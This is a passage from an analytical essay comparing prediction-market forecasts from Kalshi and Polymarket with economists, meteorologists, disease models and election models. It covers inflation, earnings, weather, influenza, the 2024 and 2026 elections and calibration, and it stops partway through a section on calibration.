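| Unemployment rate | Bloomberg consensus | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve's rate | Fed funds futures | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

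Kalshi's error on headline inflation was 15 to 22% lower than the economists', depending on how one summarizes the prices. With the median or the mode, the difference is significant only at the 10% level. It is also small, at less than 0.02 percentage points, while the government reports inflation in steps of 0.1 point. On core inflation and unemployment, the market and the economists were about equally accurate. Five months before a Federal Reserve meeting, Kalshi's errors were very similar to those of the professionals in the New York Fed's survey.

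Market prices that are only as accurate as a good survey are still useful, because the survey appears once every six weeks and prices change all day. The distributions were also fairly well calibrated, although prices somewhat overstated the chances of high inflation and high unemployment. Diercks and colleagues suspect a risk premium, meaning some traders pay extra for contracts that pay out in bad times.

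### The half-point cut of September 2024

The last row of the table shows that Kalshi's median and mode matched the Federal Reserve's decision at every meeting since 2022, but Diercks and colleagues trace Kalshi's advantage over the futures to one meeting. On 18 September 2024, the Federal Reserve cut its rate by half a percentage point, while the consensus recorded by CME Group (2024) was for a quarter-point cut.

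Eight days before the decision, Reuters (2024) polled 101 economists and found nine who expected a half-point cut. Futures prices implied a chance of about one in four. On Thursday 12 September, newspapers reported that the decision would be close. By the following Monday, MNI (2024), a financial news service, had seen only two analysts' previews that forecast a half-point cut, from JPMorgan and Wrightson ICAP. Most analysts who wrote after the newspaper reports acknowledged the risk of a larger cut but kept their original forecast. Traders reacted more strongly. Shortly before the decision, Newsquawk, another news service, put the probability implied by money markets at 60%, while Cooper (2024), in *Fed Review*, described market pricing as roughly 50/50.

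Traders read the newspaper reports better than most economists did. But the poll exaggerates how wrong the economists were, because it recorded only the outcome each one thought most likely. An economist who gave the larger cut a 45% chance would still have answered "a quarter of a point", so the fact that nine out of 101 predicted the larger cut does not mean that economists as a group gave it a 9% chance.

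Kalshi's perfect record is also due in large part to rounding. If a market gives a quarter-point cut and a half-point cut a 50% chance each, its mean forecast is a cut of 0.375 points, which will be wrong by 0.125 points whichever happens. The mode avoids this error by picking whichever cut is slightly more likely. Kalshi's own mean had the same average error as the futures. If Newsquawk's 60% is right, rounding the futures to the nearest quarter-point would also have given the correct answer.

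The return on the contrarian bet depended on when someone made it. A dollar bet on the half-point cut returned about four dollars at the odds of 10 September, but at most two just before the announcement, because the price had already moved away from the economists' view.

*Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) describes a later disagreement between the two markets. Before the Federal Reserve's July 2026 meeting, futures prices implied a two-thirds chance that it would leave rates unchanged, and Kalshi's price was up to ten percentage points higher. The Federal Reserve did leave rates unchanged, but this is very weak evidence that Kalshi's estimate was better. It would take about 160 such meetings, or 20 years of them, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true probability of 77% from one of 67% at the 5% significance level.

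### Comparisons by companies with something to sell

Kalshi (2025) announced that it "outperforms Wall Street by 40%" on inflation. Its own researchers did the study, and the company has an interest in the result because it earns money when people trade. Odaily's *Kalshi's first research report is out* (2025) reprints the study in translation. The study covers a little over 25 monthly releases of the annual inflation rate, from February 2023 to mid-2025. One week before each release, when institutions typically publish their forecasts, the average error of Kalshi's prices was 40.1% lower than that of the consensus forecast.

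That is about twice the lead that Diercks and colleagues found. The two studies cover different periods and may not use the same consensus, and in a sample of 25 months a few large errors can change the average a lot. The independent estimate, whose data also start earlier, seems safer.

Kalshi puts more emphasis on what it calls "shock alpha", an error 50% lower than the consensus in months when inflation surprised economists. But the study defines a shock as a month in which the consensus was wrong by more than 0.1 points. Suppose two equally good forecasters each miss by 0.2 points in half of all months, independently, and are exactly right in the others. In the months when the first misses, the first has an average error of 0.2 and the second 0.1, so the second appears to be 50% better. In the remaining months, the second would look worse by the same 0.1 points. Kalshi's prices did about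 as well as the consensus in normal months, so the overall lead in this sample is real, but one would expect a larger lead during shocks from the definition alone.

When Kalshi and the economists' consensus differed by at least 0.1 points a week ahead, Kalshi was closer 75% of the time, though this figure also comes from a small number of months.

Angelini, an economist at the University of Bologna, found in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) that the market's extra information was in the probabilities of extreme outcomes. After an inflation surprise, these probabilities changed, but the mean of Kalshi's distribution showed no systematic tendency to move away from the next Reuters consensus. When the previous month's inflation was 0.1 points above the consensus, traders raised the chance of monthly inflation above 0.3% by about 4.7 percentage points, even after Angelini allowed for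 the economists' current forecast. These probabilities helped to predict high inflation, including in months when the mean stayed close to the consensus. Traders can therefore agree with economists' central forecast but disagree about the risks, and a comparison of average errors will miss that disagreement. Katz similarly told Fortune (2026) that a forecaster benefits from seeing how uncertain other people are.

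Good Judgment has the opposite commercial interest to Kalshi's, because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, people it selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by Karvetski, who works for the company, compares their forecasts with Polymarket's prices on 25 meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. Each forecast gave probabilities for a rise, a cut or no change in interest rates. The superforecasters had a better Brier score on 76% of 1,756 daily comparisons, and averaged 0.135 to Polymarket's 0.159. With each meeting weighted equally, the averages were 0.102 and 0.126.

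The number of days makes this result look more conclusive than it is. Forecasts for the same meeting barely change from one day to the next, so the effective sample is closer to 25 than to 1,756, and Karvetski reports no test of significance. In September 2024, a quarter-point cut and a half-point cut would both have counted as "cut", so the test doesn't cover the size of the cut, the one question on which Kalshi's perfect record depends. Still, the gap is fairly large, and it goes against the idea that a market price is the best available forecast. A small panel that can see the price and disagree with it may well forecast better.

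### Company earnings

Polymarket began listing contracts on company earnings in September 2025. A typical contract pays $1 if the company's quarterly earnings per share are higher than the average analyst forecast on the day the contract opens, usually about a week before the announcement. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, studied the first 299 contracts. They counted a price above 50 cents as a prediction that the company would beat the forecast. The market was right 68% of the time a week before the announcement and 77% the day before. Analysts were right 62% of the time.

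The analysts, however, forecast an amount of money rather than a "beat" or a "miss", and the average of their forecasts is the threshold in the contract. To score them, Gómez-Cram and colleagues counted an upward revision of a forecast after the contract opened as a prediction of "beat" and a downward one as a prediction of "miss".

This is a hard test for analysts because companies usually beat the consensus. In this sample 74% did, so always guessing "beat" would have been much more accurate than the analysts and also more accurate than the market's prices a week before the announcement. The day-before prices were more accurate than this rule by about three percentage points, or roughly ten contracts out of 294.

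FitzGerald (2026), in *Polymarket Bettors Called Earnings Right 78.5% of the Time*, explains why the threshold is so low. Managers "walk down" the analysts during the quarter, steering them towards a number the company is confident of beating. Analysts have reasons to go along, since they want access to management and a forecast far from everyone else's can hurt their careers. Gómez-Cram and colleagues show that the share of companies beating the consensus has risen from about 45% in 1983 to about 75%.

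FitzGerald's headline figure comes from a study by Daniel Rabetti, Jiaqi Shao and Che Zhang, which put the analysts' accuracy at 43.7%. The study used 469 Polymarket contracts from September 2025 to February 2026, according to LeCompte's *Prediction Markets Are Better than Humans as Earnings Analysts?* (2026). On a yes-or-no question, 43.7% is worse than a coin toss, and a score that low reflects the walk-down more than what analysts know. The bettors' 78.5% may not be much better than always guessing "beat", since the brokerage Wolfe Research puts the normal beat rate at 81%, according to JBizNews' *Anonymous Polymarket Bettors Predict Earnings Better Than Wall Street*.

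Prices are more informative when they go against the usual pattern. In the data of Gómez-Cram and colleagues, about 18% of contracts cost less than 50 cents on the day before the announcement, and about 61% of those companies missed, compared with 26% of all companies. Wolfe found a similar but weaker effect. When Polymarket's users expected a miss, the company missed 44% of the time, compared with the normal 18%, so most of the companies they expected to miss still beat the forecast.

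Traders also reacted faster than analysts. On 2 October 2025 Tesla announced more deliveries than analysts had expected, and the price of its "beat" contract rose from 44 to 80 cents in under an hour, before analysts raised their forecasts. Tesla then missed the threshold, so the traders who had bought the contract on the news lost their money.

Betting that companies would beat the analysts' forecast would have won 74% of the time in this sample, but would have earned little, if anything. The average "beat" contract cost about 70 cents the day before the announcement, because other traders also knew about the walk-down. Buying all of them would have earned about three cents per contract before costs, which Gómez-Cram and colleagues cannot statistically distinguish from zero.

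### Tomorrow's high temperature

Meteorologists aren't pressured to forecast too low, so comparing markets with their forecasts is a better test of whether traders know something that experts don't. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) used Kalshi's contracts on the next day's maximum temperature in seven US cities, covering 7,590 city-days up to August 2026. The strongest public forecast was the National Blend of Models, in which the National Weather Service combines and corrects the output of many weather models.

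Kalshi's root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) was 2.44°F after the first hour of trading on the day before, compared with 2.70°F for the Blend. The market's error was about 10% lower then and 11% lower the next morning. The market was more accurate in every city except Miami.

Traders can read every public forecast before they bet, so they could beat the Blend just by starting from it and correcting it occasionally. Crosier therefore built a tougher benchmark, a weighted combination of all six public forecasts, with weights re-estimated each day from past data alone. Kalshi's lead over the combination was 3.1% in the first hour and 4.3% in the evening. By the next morning it was 3.0%, which is significant only at the 10% level. Anyone could thus have gained about two-thirds of the market's initial advantage over the Blend by weighting the public forecasts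 this way.

Traders improved on the official forecast most where it was least accurate. From November to June, when the Blend's error was 3°F or more, the market beat it by 10 to 16%, compared with 1 to 4% from July to October. The margins were widest in Philadelphia, Chicago and New York in winter, when the main difficulty is timing the arrival of a cold front. In Chicago, traders differed from the Blend by at least 2°F on 20% of days. In Miami, where the weather changes little and the Blend's error was 1.6°F, they stayed within 2°F of it on 98% of days and gained nothing by departing from it.

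Crosier also reports that the Blend moves about four times as far towards the market as the market moves towards the Blend. The Blend shifts by about 0.04°F for each degree of disagreement with the market, and the market shifts by about the same amount for each degree the Blend is revised, so the ratio of four only reflects that disagreements are typically larger than revisions. The stronger evidence is that prices do not jump when a new forecast comes out, which suggests that traders have already anticipated most of what it contains.

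Piers Corbyn would find Kalshi harder to beat than William Hill was, because Kalshi's prices are more accurate than the official forecast in most cities.

### Influenza and measles

Markets did much worse on infectious diseases. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, examined 16 weekly Polymarket events on the cumulative rate of influenza hospitalisations in the US between January and May 2026. They compared the prices with forecasts from FluSight, a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) project that collects weekly forecasts from research groups and combines them into an ensemble.

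Polymarket scored in the bottom quarter of the individual models and did worse than the ensemble on every measure. A poor forecast can still improve a combined one if it contains information the others lack, so Dudley and Magdaleno tried mixing Polymarket with the ensemble in every proportion. The best mixture gave the market no weight under the Brier and logarithmic scores. Under a third measure, the best mixture gave it 18%, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

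For measles, where no such ensemble exists, they used an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its past values. The model scored better than Polymarket in every month from January to April 2026. Traders could have looked up the same case counts and run the same model in minutes, and they also had access to news that the model didn't use.

Dudley and Magdaleno say that their method favours the market, because they average its prices over the whole life of each contract, including late prices that reflect newer data. But the average also includes early prices, some of which may be older than the forecasts they are compared with. The data cover only 16 weeks of influenza and four months of measles, so the exact margins don't mean much.

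Traders in the first influenza market put a total probability of 7.8% on values below the count the CDC had already published, even though a cumulative count cannot fall. Anyone could have sold those contracts for a nearly certain profit. That probability fell to about 1% within two weeks but never reached zero.

Dudley and Magdaleno blame thin trading ($15,000 to $25,000 a week) and a lack of traders who know any epidemiology. Thin trading cannot be the whole explanation, because prices on Polymarket's earnings contracts were informative even though the contracts attracted only about $23,000 each on average. The lack of expertise seems more important. Employees, customers and suppliers may each know something about a company that analysts don't, but few people outside the research groups have private information about next week's national hospitalisation rate. With so little money at stake,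 an epidemiologist has little reason to correct the price.

### When departing from the experts has paid

In each of these fields, the market's advantage shrinks or disappears when the benchmark improves.

| | Against an easier benchmark | Against a harder one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headline inflation | Kalshi's own study of the consensus: error 40% lower | Bloomberg consensus just before release: 15 to 22% lower |
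| Federal Reserve, September 2024 | Economists' poll: nine of 101 expected the actual cut | Fed funds futures: also at about 50% or higher |
| Company earnings, day before | Direction of analysts' revisions: 77% right against 62% | Always guessing "beat": 77% against 74% |
| Next-day temperature, first hour | National Blend of Models: error 10% lower | Weighted mix of public forecasts: 3% lower |
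| Influenza | Weakest FluSight models: market slightly ahead | FluSight ensemble: market clearly behind |

Traders did best by departing from the experts' figure when that figure was not an honest best guess about the question in the contract. Analysts' earnings forecasts are the clearest case, and the economists' poll of September 2024 is a milder one, since it reduced a close call to a single answer. Departing from the experts' figure also helped, though less, when the experts were trying hard but the problem was difficult, as with winter cold fronts. It failed when the experts had already pooled many independent forecasts and traders had nothing to add.

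The market price has most of this advantage. To profit, an individual trader has to disagree with the price as well as with the experts. The best evidence here that anyone can do that reliably is Karvetski's comparison, which comes from a company that sells the forecasts being compared.

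## The 2024 US presidential election and the 2026 midterms

Elections made prediction markets famous, but the US elects a president only every four years, so presidential elections offer far fewer chances to check a forecast than monthly inflation figures do.

In autumn 2024, prediction markets put Donald Trump's chance of winning five to ten percentage points higher than the leading polling models, which estimate each candidate's chance from opinion polls and other data. In the last month of the campaign, the models gave Trump a 50 or 51% chance, and the large markets gave him 57 to 60%. Someone who bought Trump contracts at 57 cents was betting against the experts and also thought that even the market's higher price was too low.

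Critics had two explanations for the gap. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) describes both and then tests the first, that traders did not resemble voters. Polymarket's users pay in cryptocurrency, which men own more often than women, and men leaned towards Trump. Nate Silver, who publishes the Silver Bulletin model and was then a paid adviser to Polymarket, told CNBC that market prices were "calibrated based on vibe and chatter". The second explanation was manipulation. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested this to the Wall Street Journal but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, when the biggest buyer's identity and motive became known.

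### Théo's bet

The buyer, a French trader who called himself Théo, had bet $42 million on a Republican victory through four Polymarket accounts, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* At one point he held more than 20% of the contracts that would pay if Trump won. The largest holder of contracts on Kamala Harris had 7%.

Théo told the Wall Street Journal that he had no political aim and thought the polls were wrong. In his view, some Trump voters would not admit their choice to a pollster. Asking people how they expect their neighbours to vote should avoid this problem, because nobody has to reveal their own vote. A few public polls had asked both questions, and Harris did several points worse on the one about neighbours. Théo then paid a polling company to run similar surveys. He said the results strongly favoured Trump, but he did not release them. After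 the election, the Journal put his profit at nearly $50 million. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, later linked more accounts to him and estimated his profit at about $85 million.

DL News reports that on one of these bets he stood to lose $26 million or make $47 million. If $47 million was the total payout, he paid about 55 cents per contract, which fits Polymarket's prices that autumn. At the models' 50% probability, the bet would then have had an expected loss of about $2.5 million.

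Hanson had hoped for dissenters like Théo, who pay for new research because they can trade on the result. But unlike the laboratory in Hanson's neutrino example, which publishes its experiment, Théo kept his surveys private. Other people saw only the price and still can't check whether the question about neighbours was informative or Théo was lucky.

It is also unclear how far Théo moved the price. Over the last month, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's and one to two points above those of the British bookmakers and Betfair, a betting exchange. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of that difference he caused. The other markets were still at least six points above the models, although their traders could see Polymarket's price and may have followed it.

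### How the forecasters scored

Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf anonymised trading records from its election markets, covering the period from 4 October 2024, when it first listed them, to election day. Traders bought $338 million of contracts in that time. Kalshi has an interest in the findings, but the accuracy comparison relies mostly on prices and forecasts that were public at the time.

Crane and Strumpf calculated a Brier score for every forecaster on every day from 7 October and averaged the results. In the national race, the four markets without a tight limit on stakes scored between 0.166 (Polymarket) and 0.185 (Kalshi), with Betfair and the bookmakers in between. Among the three models, Silver Bulletin scored 0.241, and FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist* each scored 0.252. PredictIt, an exchange that let each trader invest at most $850 per contract, scored 0.219.

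| Contests | Bought on Kalshi | Kalshi | Polymarket | FiveThirtyEight | *The Economist* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| Seven battleground states | part of the $48 million below | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| All 56 state and district contests for president | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
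| 24 House districts | $0.2 million | 0.241 | 0.229 (16 districts) | 0.192 | none |

The 24 House districts are the exception, because Kalshi's prices were more accurate than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts in only four of them. Kalshi opened those contracts six days before the election.

Crane and Strumpf also ask whether anyone could have made money by trusting a model. Each day, a hypothetical trader compares the model's forecast with Kalshi's prices and buys one contract on whichever side is priced below the model's probability. In the national race, a trader following *The Economist*'s model lost the whole stake, and traders following the other two models lost 92 cents per dollar. In the House districts, a trader following FiveThirtyEight's model earned 58 cents per dollar.

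### What one result can show

The national scores all depend on a single event, so the ranking shows only who gave Trump the highest probability. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Scoring the forecasts on 30 successive days doesn't help, because all 30 scores depend on the same result. The last column below shows what the same forecasts would have scored if Harris had won.

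| | Average chance given to Trump | Brier score | Score if Harris had won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 | 0.36 |
| Kalshi | 57% | 0.185 | 0.33 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 | 0.28 |
| The three models | 50 to 51% | 0.241 to 0.252 | 0.25 to 0.26 |

If you thought before the election that 60% and 50% were equally likely to be the right probability of a Trump victory, his win raises the chance that 60% was right from 50% to 55%, because a win is 1.2 times as probable under 60% as under 50%. Théo's winning bet is slightly stronger evidence that he was right. If his surveys had led him to estimate 90% when the market price was 55%, the same reasoning would raise the chance that he was right from 50% to 62%.

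The profit test has the same weakness. *The Economist* always gave Trump a lower chance than Kalshi did, so the trader following its forecast bought Harris every day. If Harris had won, that trader would have more than doubled their money.

Kalshi beat both models in all seven battleground states, but this is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. Trump won all seven, and when polls miss in one state they tend to miss in the same direction in the others. A forecaster who was a few points more favourable to Trump everywhere would have looked better in all seven.

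Senate races are a fairer test because each party won some of the close ones. Kalshi, Polymarket and FiveThirtyEight were almost equally accurate in those races. Crane and Strumpf attribute the poor House prices to thin trading, which is plausible because Senate contracts attracted about forty times as much money. But the markets also had their big lead only in the contests decided by one national swing to Trump. A week of data from 24 districts is too little to separate these explanations, as Crane and Strumpf largely accept.

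In 2016, when Trump also won, FiveThirtyEight's model did better than PredictIt. On the day before the election, PredictIt priced Trump at 22 cents, while the model's final forecast gave him about a 29% chance. Their Brier scores were 0.61 and 0.50 respectively (lower is better). This result is no better evidence for models than the 2024 result is for markets.

Election betting has a longer record in New York, where people bet openly on presidential races from the 1880s. Crane and Strumpf cite earlier work by Strumpf and the historian Paul Rhode showing that the favourite won every election but one from 1884 to 1940. For most of that period there were no scientific polls to compare the betting with, because pollsters ran the first ones in 1935.

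### Whose politics were in the price?

Crane and Strumpf agree with the critics that the traders were unrepresentative. On Kalshi, 86% were men and half were under 30. But most of the money came from Democratic areas. When traders are weighted by how much they traded, their home postcode areas had voted only 28% Republican on average.

If people bet according to their politics, Republicans and Democrats should bet differently in every group of traders, but if they bet for profit, the difference should shrink among those who trade most. Kalshi's records do not include party membership, so Crane and Strumpf inferred it from traders' addresses. A trader from an area that voted 80–20 for Trump counts as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. They then compared the share of money each side put on Republican outcomes.

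Among people who made a single trade, the Republican side put 32% of its money on Republican outcomes and the Democratic side 25%. Among people who made more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, the figure was 64% for both sides.

Casual and heavy traders also took opposite positions. In the presidential market, users with a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris, and they lost 56 cents per dollar across all their trades. Those with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 0.2% of users and 79% of the volume. They put 64% of their money on Trump and earned 1.5 cents per dollar traded.

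This is good evidence against the demographic criticism. If Kalshi's price had simply reflected where its traders lived, it would have favoured Harris. But Crane and Strumpf seem to go too far in calling their findings the first direct confirmation of the marginal-trader hypothesis in a major election market. The hypothesis holds that active profit-seekers set the price, whatever the average participant believes.

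About four-fifths of the heavy traders' volume came from people who held contracts on both candidates. The prices they paid implied that they would win 51.4% of the time, and they won 50.7% of the time. Their prices were fair, but their results show no sign that they knew more than the market. Traders like these can earn the gap between buying and selling prices, or keep Kalshi's price in line with other exchanges, without a view on the election.

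The heavy traders who did take a side still showed some partisanship. Those from strongly Republican areas put about 20 percentage points more on Republican outcomes than those from strongly Democratic areas. The group as a whole won 60% of the time at prices that implied 51%, but Crane and Strumpf concede that one election is not enough to rule out luck.

They also acknowledge that they cannot tell where the price came from. If Kalshi's traders were following Polymarket, the price may partly reflect Théo's surveys rather than the judgement of many independent traders.

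PredictIt limits stakes, which stops heavy traders from dominating. Crane and Strumpf could see the actual party registration of some traders there. In 2016, registered Republicans bet 58% of their contracts on Trump and registered Democrats 36%, a much wider gap than on Kalshi.

### Clinton and Huang's less favourable study

Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. They found that PredictIt got 93% of its markets right, Kalshi 78% and Polymarket 67%, according to DL News.

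Kalshi's spokesman, Jack Such, objected that the right test is calibration, and that Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate" on that measure. His objection to the percentages is fair, because if an exchange correctly prices the favorites in ten close races at 55 cents, four or five of them should lose. The three exchanges also listed different contracts, so PredictIt may have had easier ones. On the two battleground states that PredictIt and Kalshi both listed, Crane and Strumpf found Kalshi slightly more accurate, with a score of 0.182 to PredictIt's 0.193 (lower is better).

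But calibration leaves out discrimination. Clinton and Huang also used Brier scores and log loss, which take account of both.

Clinton replied that accuracy was not really the point of the paper. The more serious finding was that the exchanges priced the same outcome differently and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. If traders were reacting to political news, prices on all three exchanges should have risen and fallen together. Clinton and Huang conclude that traders were mostly reacting to each other.

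The price gap between Polymarket and Kalshi supports part of this. At their average prices, a trader could have bought Trump on Kalshi for 57.1 cents and Harris on Polymarket for 40.5 cents, spending 97.6 cents on a pair that paid $1 whichever of them won. That was a nearly riskless return of 2.5% in a month before fees, yet traders did not close the gap. Polymarket officially excluded Americans, which made the trade harder for many of Kalshi's customers.

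Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Clinton and Huang report that in 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price rise one day tended to reverse the next. If that figure includes every market with any such tendency, however slight, chance alone would produce about half. They also found that contracts on a Democratic win by 6 to 7% and a Republican win by 6 to 7% sometimes moved in the same direction, although only one could pay out. Both prices should fall when a very close result becomes more likely, so moving together need not be a mistake.

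The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Prices on two exchanges can stay within a few points of each other for a month, as Crane and Strumpf found, even if most of the small daily changes are noise.

### Trading after the result in 2020

Mispricing was clearer after the 2020 election. On 7 November, the main American news organisations declared that Joe Biden had won. Weeks later, contracts on Trump still traded at roughly 10 cents on PredictIt, while his campaign challenged the result in court.

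PredictIt's rules account for some of this. The site took 10% of a trader's profit and 5% of any withdrawal. A trader who bet against Trump at 90 cents, won, and withdrew the money would have kept about 94 cents per contract, for a profit of less than $40 at the $850 limit. Above about 94 cents, the bet lost money even if Trump was certain to lose, so a Trump price of 5 cents could persist without any trader misjudging his chances. Crane and Strumpf cite an earlier study that similarly found that in 2020 a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight would have profited on PredictIt only from near-certain contracts, which fees and limits held below $1.

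The rules cannot fully explain this, because Betfair had no such limit and people there also kept backing Trump. Some of them evidently thought the courts would reverse the result. Those who bet against them made money by siding with nearly every expert against the market price.

### Three upsets in 2026

By 2026 prediction markets had a good reputation. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal on three contests, in Wisconsin, Serbia and Brazil, where the markets' strong favourite lost. The polls show that these three failures were quite different.

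In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance, but David Crowley won by less than half a percentage point. Grigera Naón (2026) notes in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that polls had also pointed to an easy win for Hong, so traders repeated the pollsters' mistake. Luana Lopes Lara, a Kalshi co-founder, responded that "5% is not 0%". Polymarket deleted a post advertising Hong's 96% chance. Earlier in the year, the markets had also been wrong about a Los Angeles mayoral primary and a Republican congressional primary in Kentucky, where they gave the favourites about a 75% chance.

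In Serbia the market did better than a prominent poll. The day before the parliamentary election of 25 October, Kalshi gave President Aleksandar Vučić's list a 73% chance (The Rio Times, 2026, *Serbia Enters Vote Silence, Polls Split*). An Ipsos poll had that list ahead by 47.4% to 40.0%. The opposition Student List won by 52.73% to 39.15% (Rojas, 2026, *Serbia's Students Celebrate Win in Belgrade*), so Ipsos missed the margin by 21 points. Polymarket's odds had narrowed to a close race while people were still voting (Morina, 2026, *Lista e studentëve dhe Vuçiqi kokë më kokë në garën online*).

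Brazil is the most damaging of the three for the markets because their odds there differed from the polls. The incumbent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, won the presidential runoff, also on 25 October, although Polymarket and Kalshi had given Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80% chance of beating him. *$130 Billion in Wealth Evaporates in One Day*, Zhang's Chinese summary of a column by Bloomberg's Jonathan Levin, reports that one poll had the candidates level and another, from the day before the vote, had Bolsonaro ahead by one point.

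Traders had reasons to favor Bolsonaro. He had won the first round with about 47% of the vote, and Rybaltowski (2026), in *Surprise win by Lula in Brazil not indicative of larger prediction market*, notes that no candidate since 1989 had won after finishing second in the first round. Observers of Brazilian politics also expected the Bolsonaro family to do better than its polls.

The last argument is close to Théo's. In both countries, polls showed a near tie and traders backed the right-wing candidate, partly because they thought polls missed some of that candidate's voters. The bet won in the US and lost in Brazil. A forecaster who treated both races as coip flips would have given the two actual results a combined probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Market prices implied about 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12.

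Brazil's market may also have been a poor one. According to Zhang's summary, Polymarket volume between the two rounds was less than $32 million, compared with $3.7 billion for the whole 2024 US presidential contest. Brazil's finance ministry had blocked access to both exchanges in April, so very few of the traders lived in the country. Foreigners can read the polls, but they are less likely than residents to notice what the polls miss.

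The Irish Times' *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) correctly defends the markets on the grounds that events priced at 20% should happen one time in five. By the same reasoning, Trump's victory in 2024 did not prove the markets right. People remember these three contests because they were surprising, so the contests can't show how often a favourite at 80 or 95 cents loses. Measuring that requires counting the outcomes of all contracts at a given price.

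### The midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026, as the markets had expected. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) lists Senate victories in Texas and Ohio among the results that matched prices, and Democrat Annie Andrews's win in South Carolina as a notable miss. An unnamed person told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate. Most American seats are safe for one party, so a forecaster could score well by picking the obvious winner in nearly every race.

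The markets and the polls both pointed to the correct overall result, so that result gives little evidence about whether the markets were more informative than the polls. In *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, Yglesias (2026) found in September that market prices were perhaps slightly less favourable to Democrats than Silver's model but basically agreed with the polls, and judged that the prices did not add much.

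A New York Times statistical analysis after the election, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets "performed no better than election forecasts" for most of the race, but did better as election day approached and "forecasts and polling became stale". The markets' advantage was probably speed, because traders can react to the day's news while forecasting models depend on new polls. Kalshi's economic contracts had a similar advantage over surveys of economists.

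Kalshi's election contracts opened only in October 2024, and Crane and Strumpf scored the national race over its final month. If 2026 is a guide, markets do best relative to models in the last month before an election, so the 2024 comparison may overstate how well they do over a whole campaign.

Some forecasters claim to have beaten the markets. In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, Morris (2026) reports that his model, FiftyPlusOne, made the most accurate forecasts of individual House races and came second to Silver Bulletin in the Senate, in a comparison that included Kalshi and Polymarket. Morris is promoting his own product, and he chose the measures in his initial ranking. Still, the House result fits what happened in 2024, when FiveThirtyEight's model, which Morris then ran, beat both exchanges in the House districts. Few traders have a reason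 to study any one of the 435 House seats, whereas a model can apply the same method to all of them with almost no extra work.

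## Calibration and the returns on unlikely outcomes

If contracts at 20 cents pay out 20% of the time, a trader who buys all of them breaks even before fees, as does a trader who sells all of them. Calibration therefore shows how people who bet against prices without special knowledge do on average. A few elections are far too small a sample to measure it, but the exchanges have now settled hundreds of thousands of contracts.

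### A million forecasts

In October 2026, a Tel Aviv University team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead published an unusually large test in *PNAS*. *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report by NEWSru.co.il, gives the sample as 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years. They came from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, a site where people forecast without trading. Forecasters answered questions on twelve subjects, from hours to years ahead.

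The abstract quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026) reports that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. An earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more cautious and reports systematic errors in some important subjects. Events involving military conflict, international relations and technology happened less often than forecast, while election events happened more often.

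Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in a pooled sample, so good overall calibration can hide a profitable contrarian bet. Someone who routinely sold contracts on wars and new technology would have had the odds in their favour. In *The Researcher Who Checked a Million Bets* (Weissberg, 2026), a podcast interview for the Israeli newspaper Globes, Gilead discusses how emotions skew forecasts about security.

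The election error is harder to understand. Only one candidate can win a race, so if every candidate's contract were too cheap, anyone could buy the full set for less than $1 and be sure of a profit. Perhaps many election questions are only about the likely winner, and the likely winner's price tends to be too low.

### When 70 cents means 83%

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, finds that pattern in political contracts. Le, of the National Economics University in Vietnam, studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025, and fitted this formula to different groups of trades:

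log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the price

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)). If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match the outcomes. When b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so favourites are too cheap and unlikely outcomes too expensive. When b is below 1, prices are too extreme. The table gives Le's values of b for Kalshi.

| Time before the contract closes | Under 1 hour | 12 to 24 hours | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
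| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

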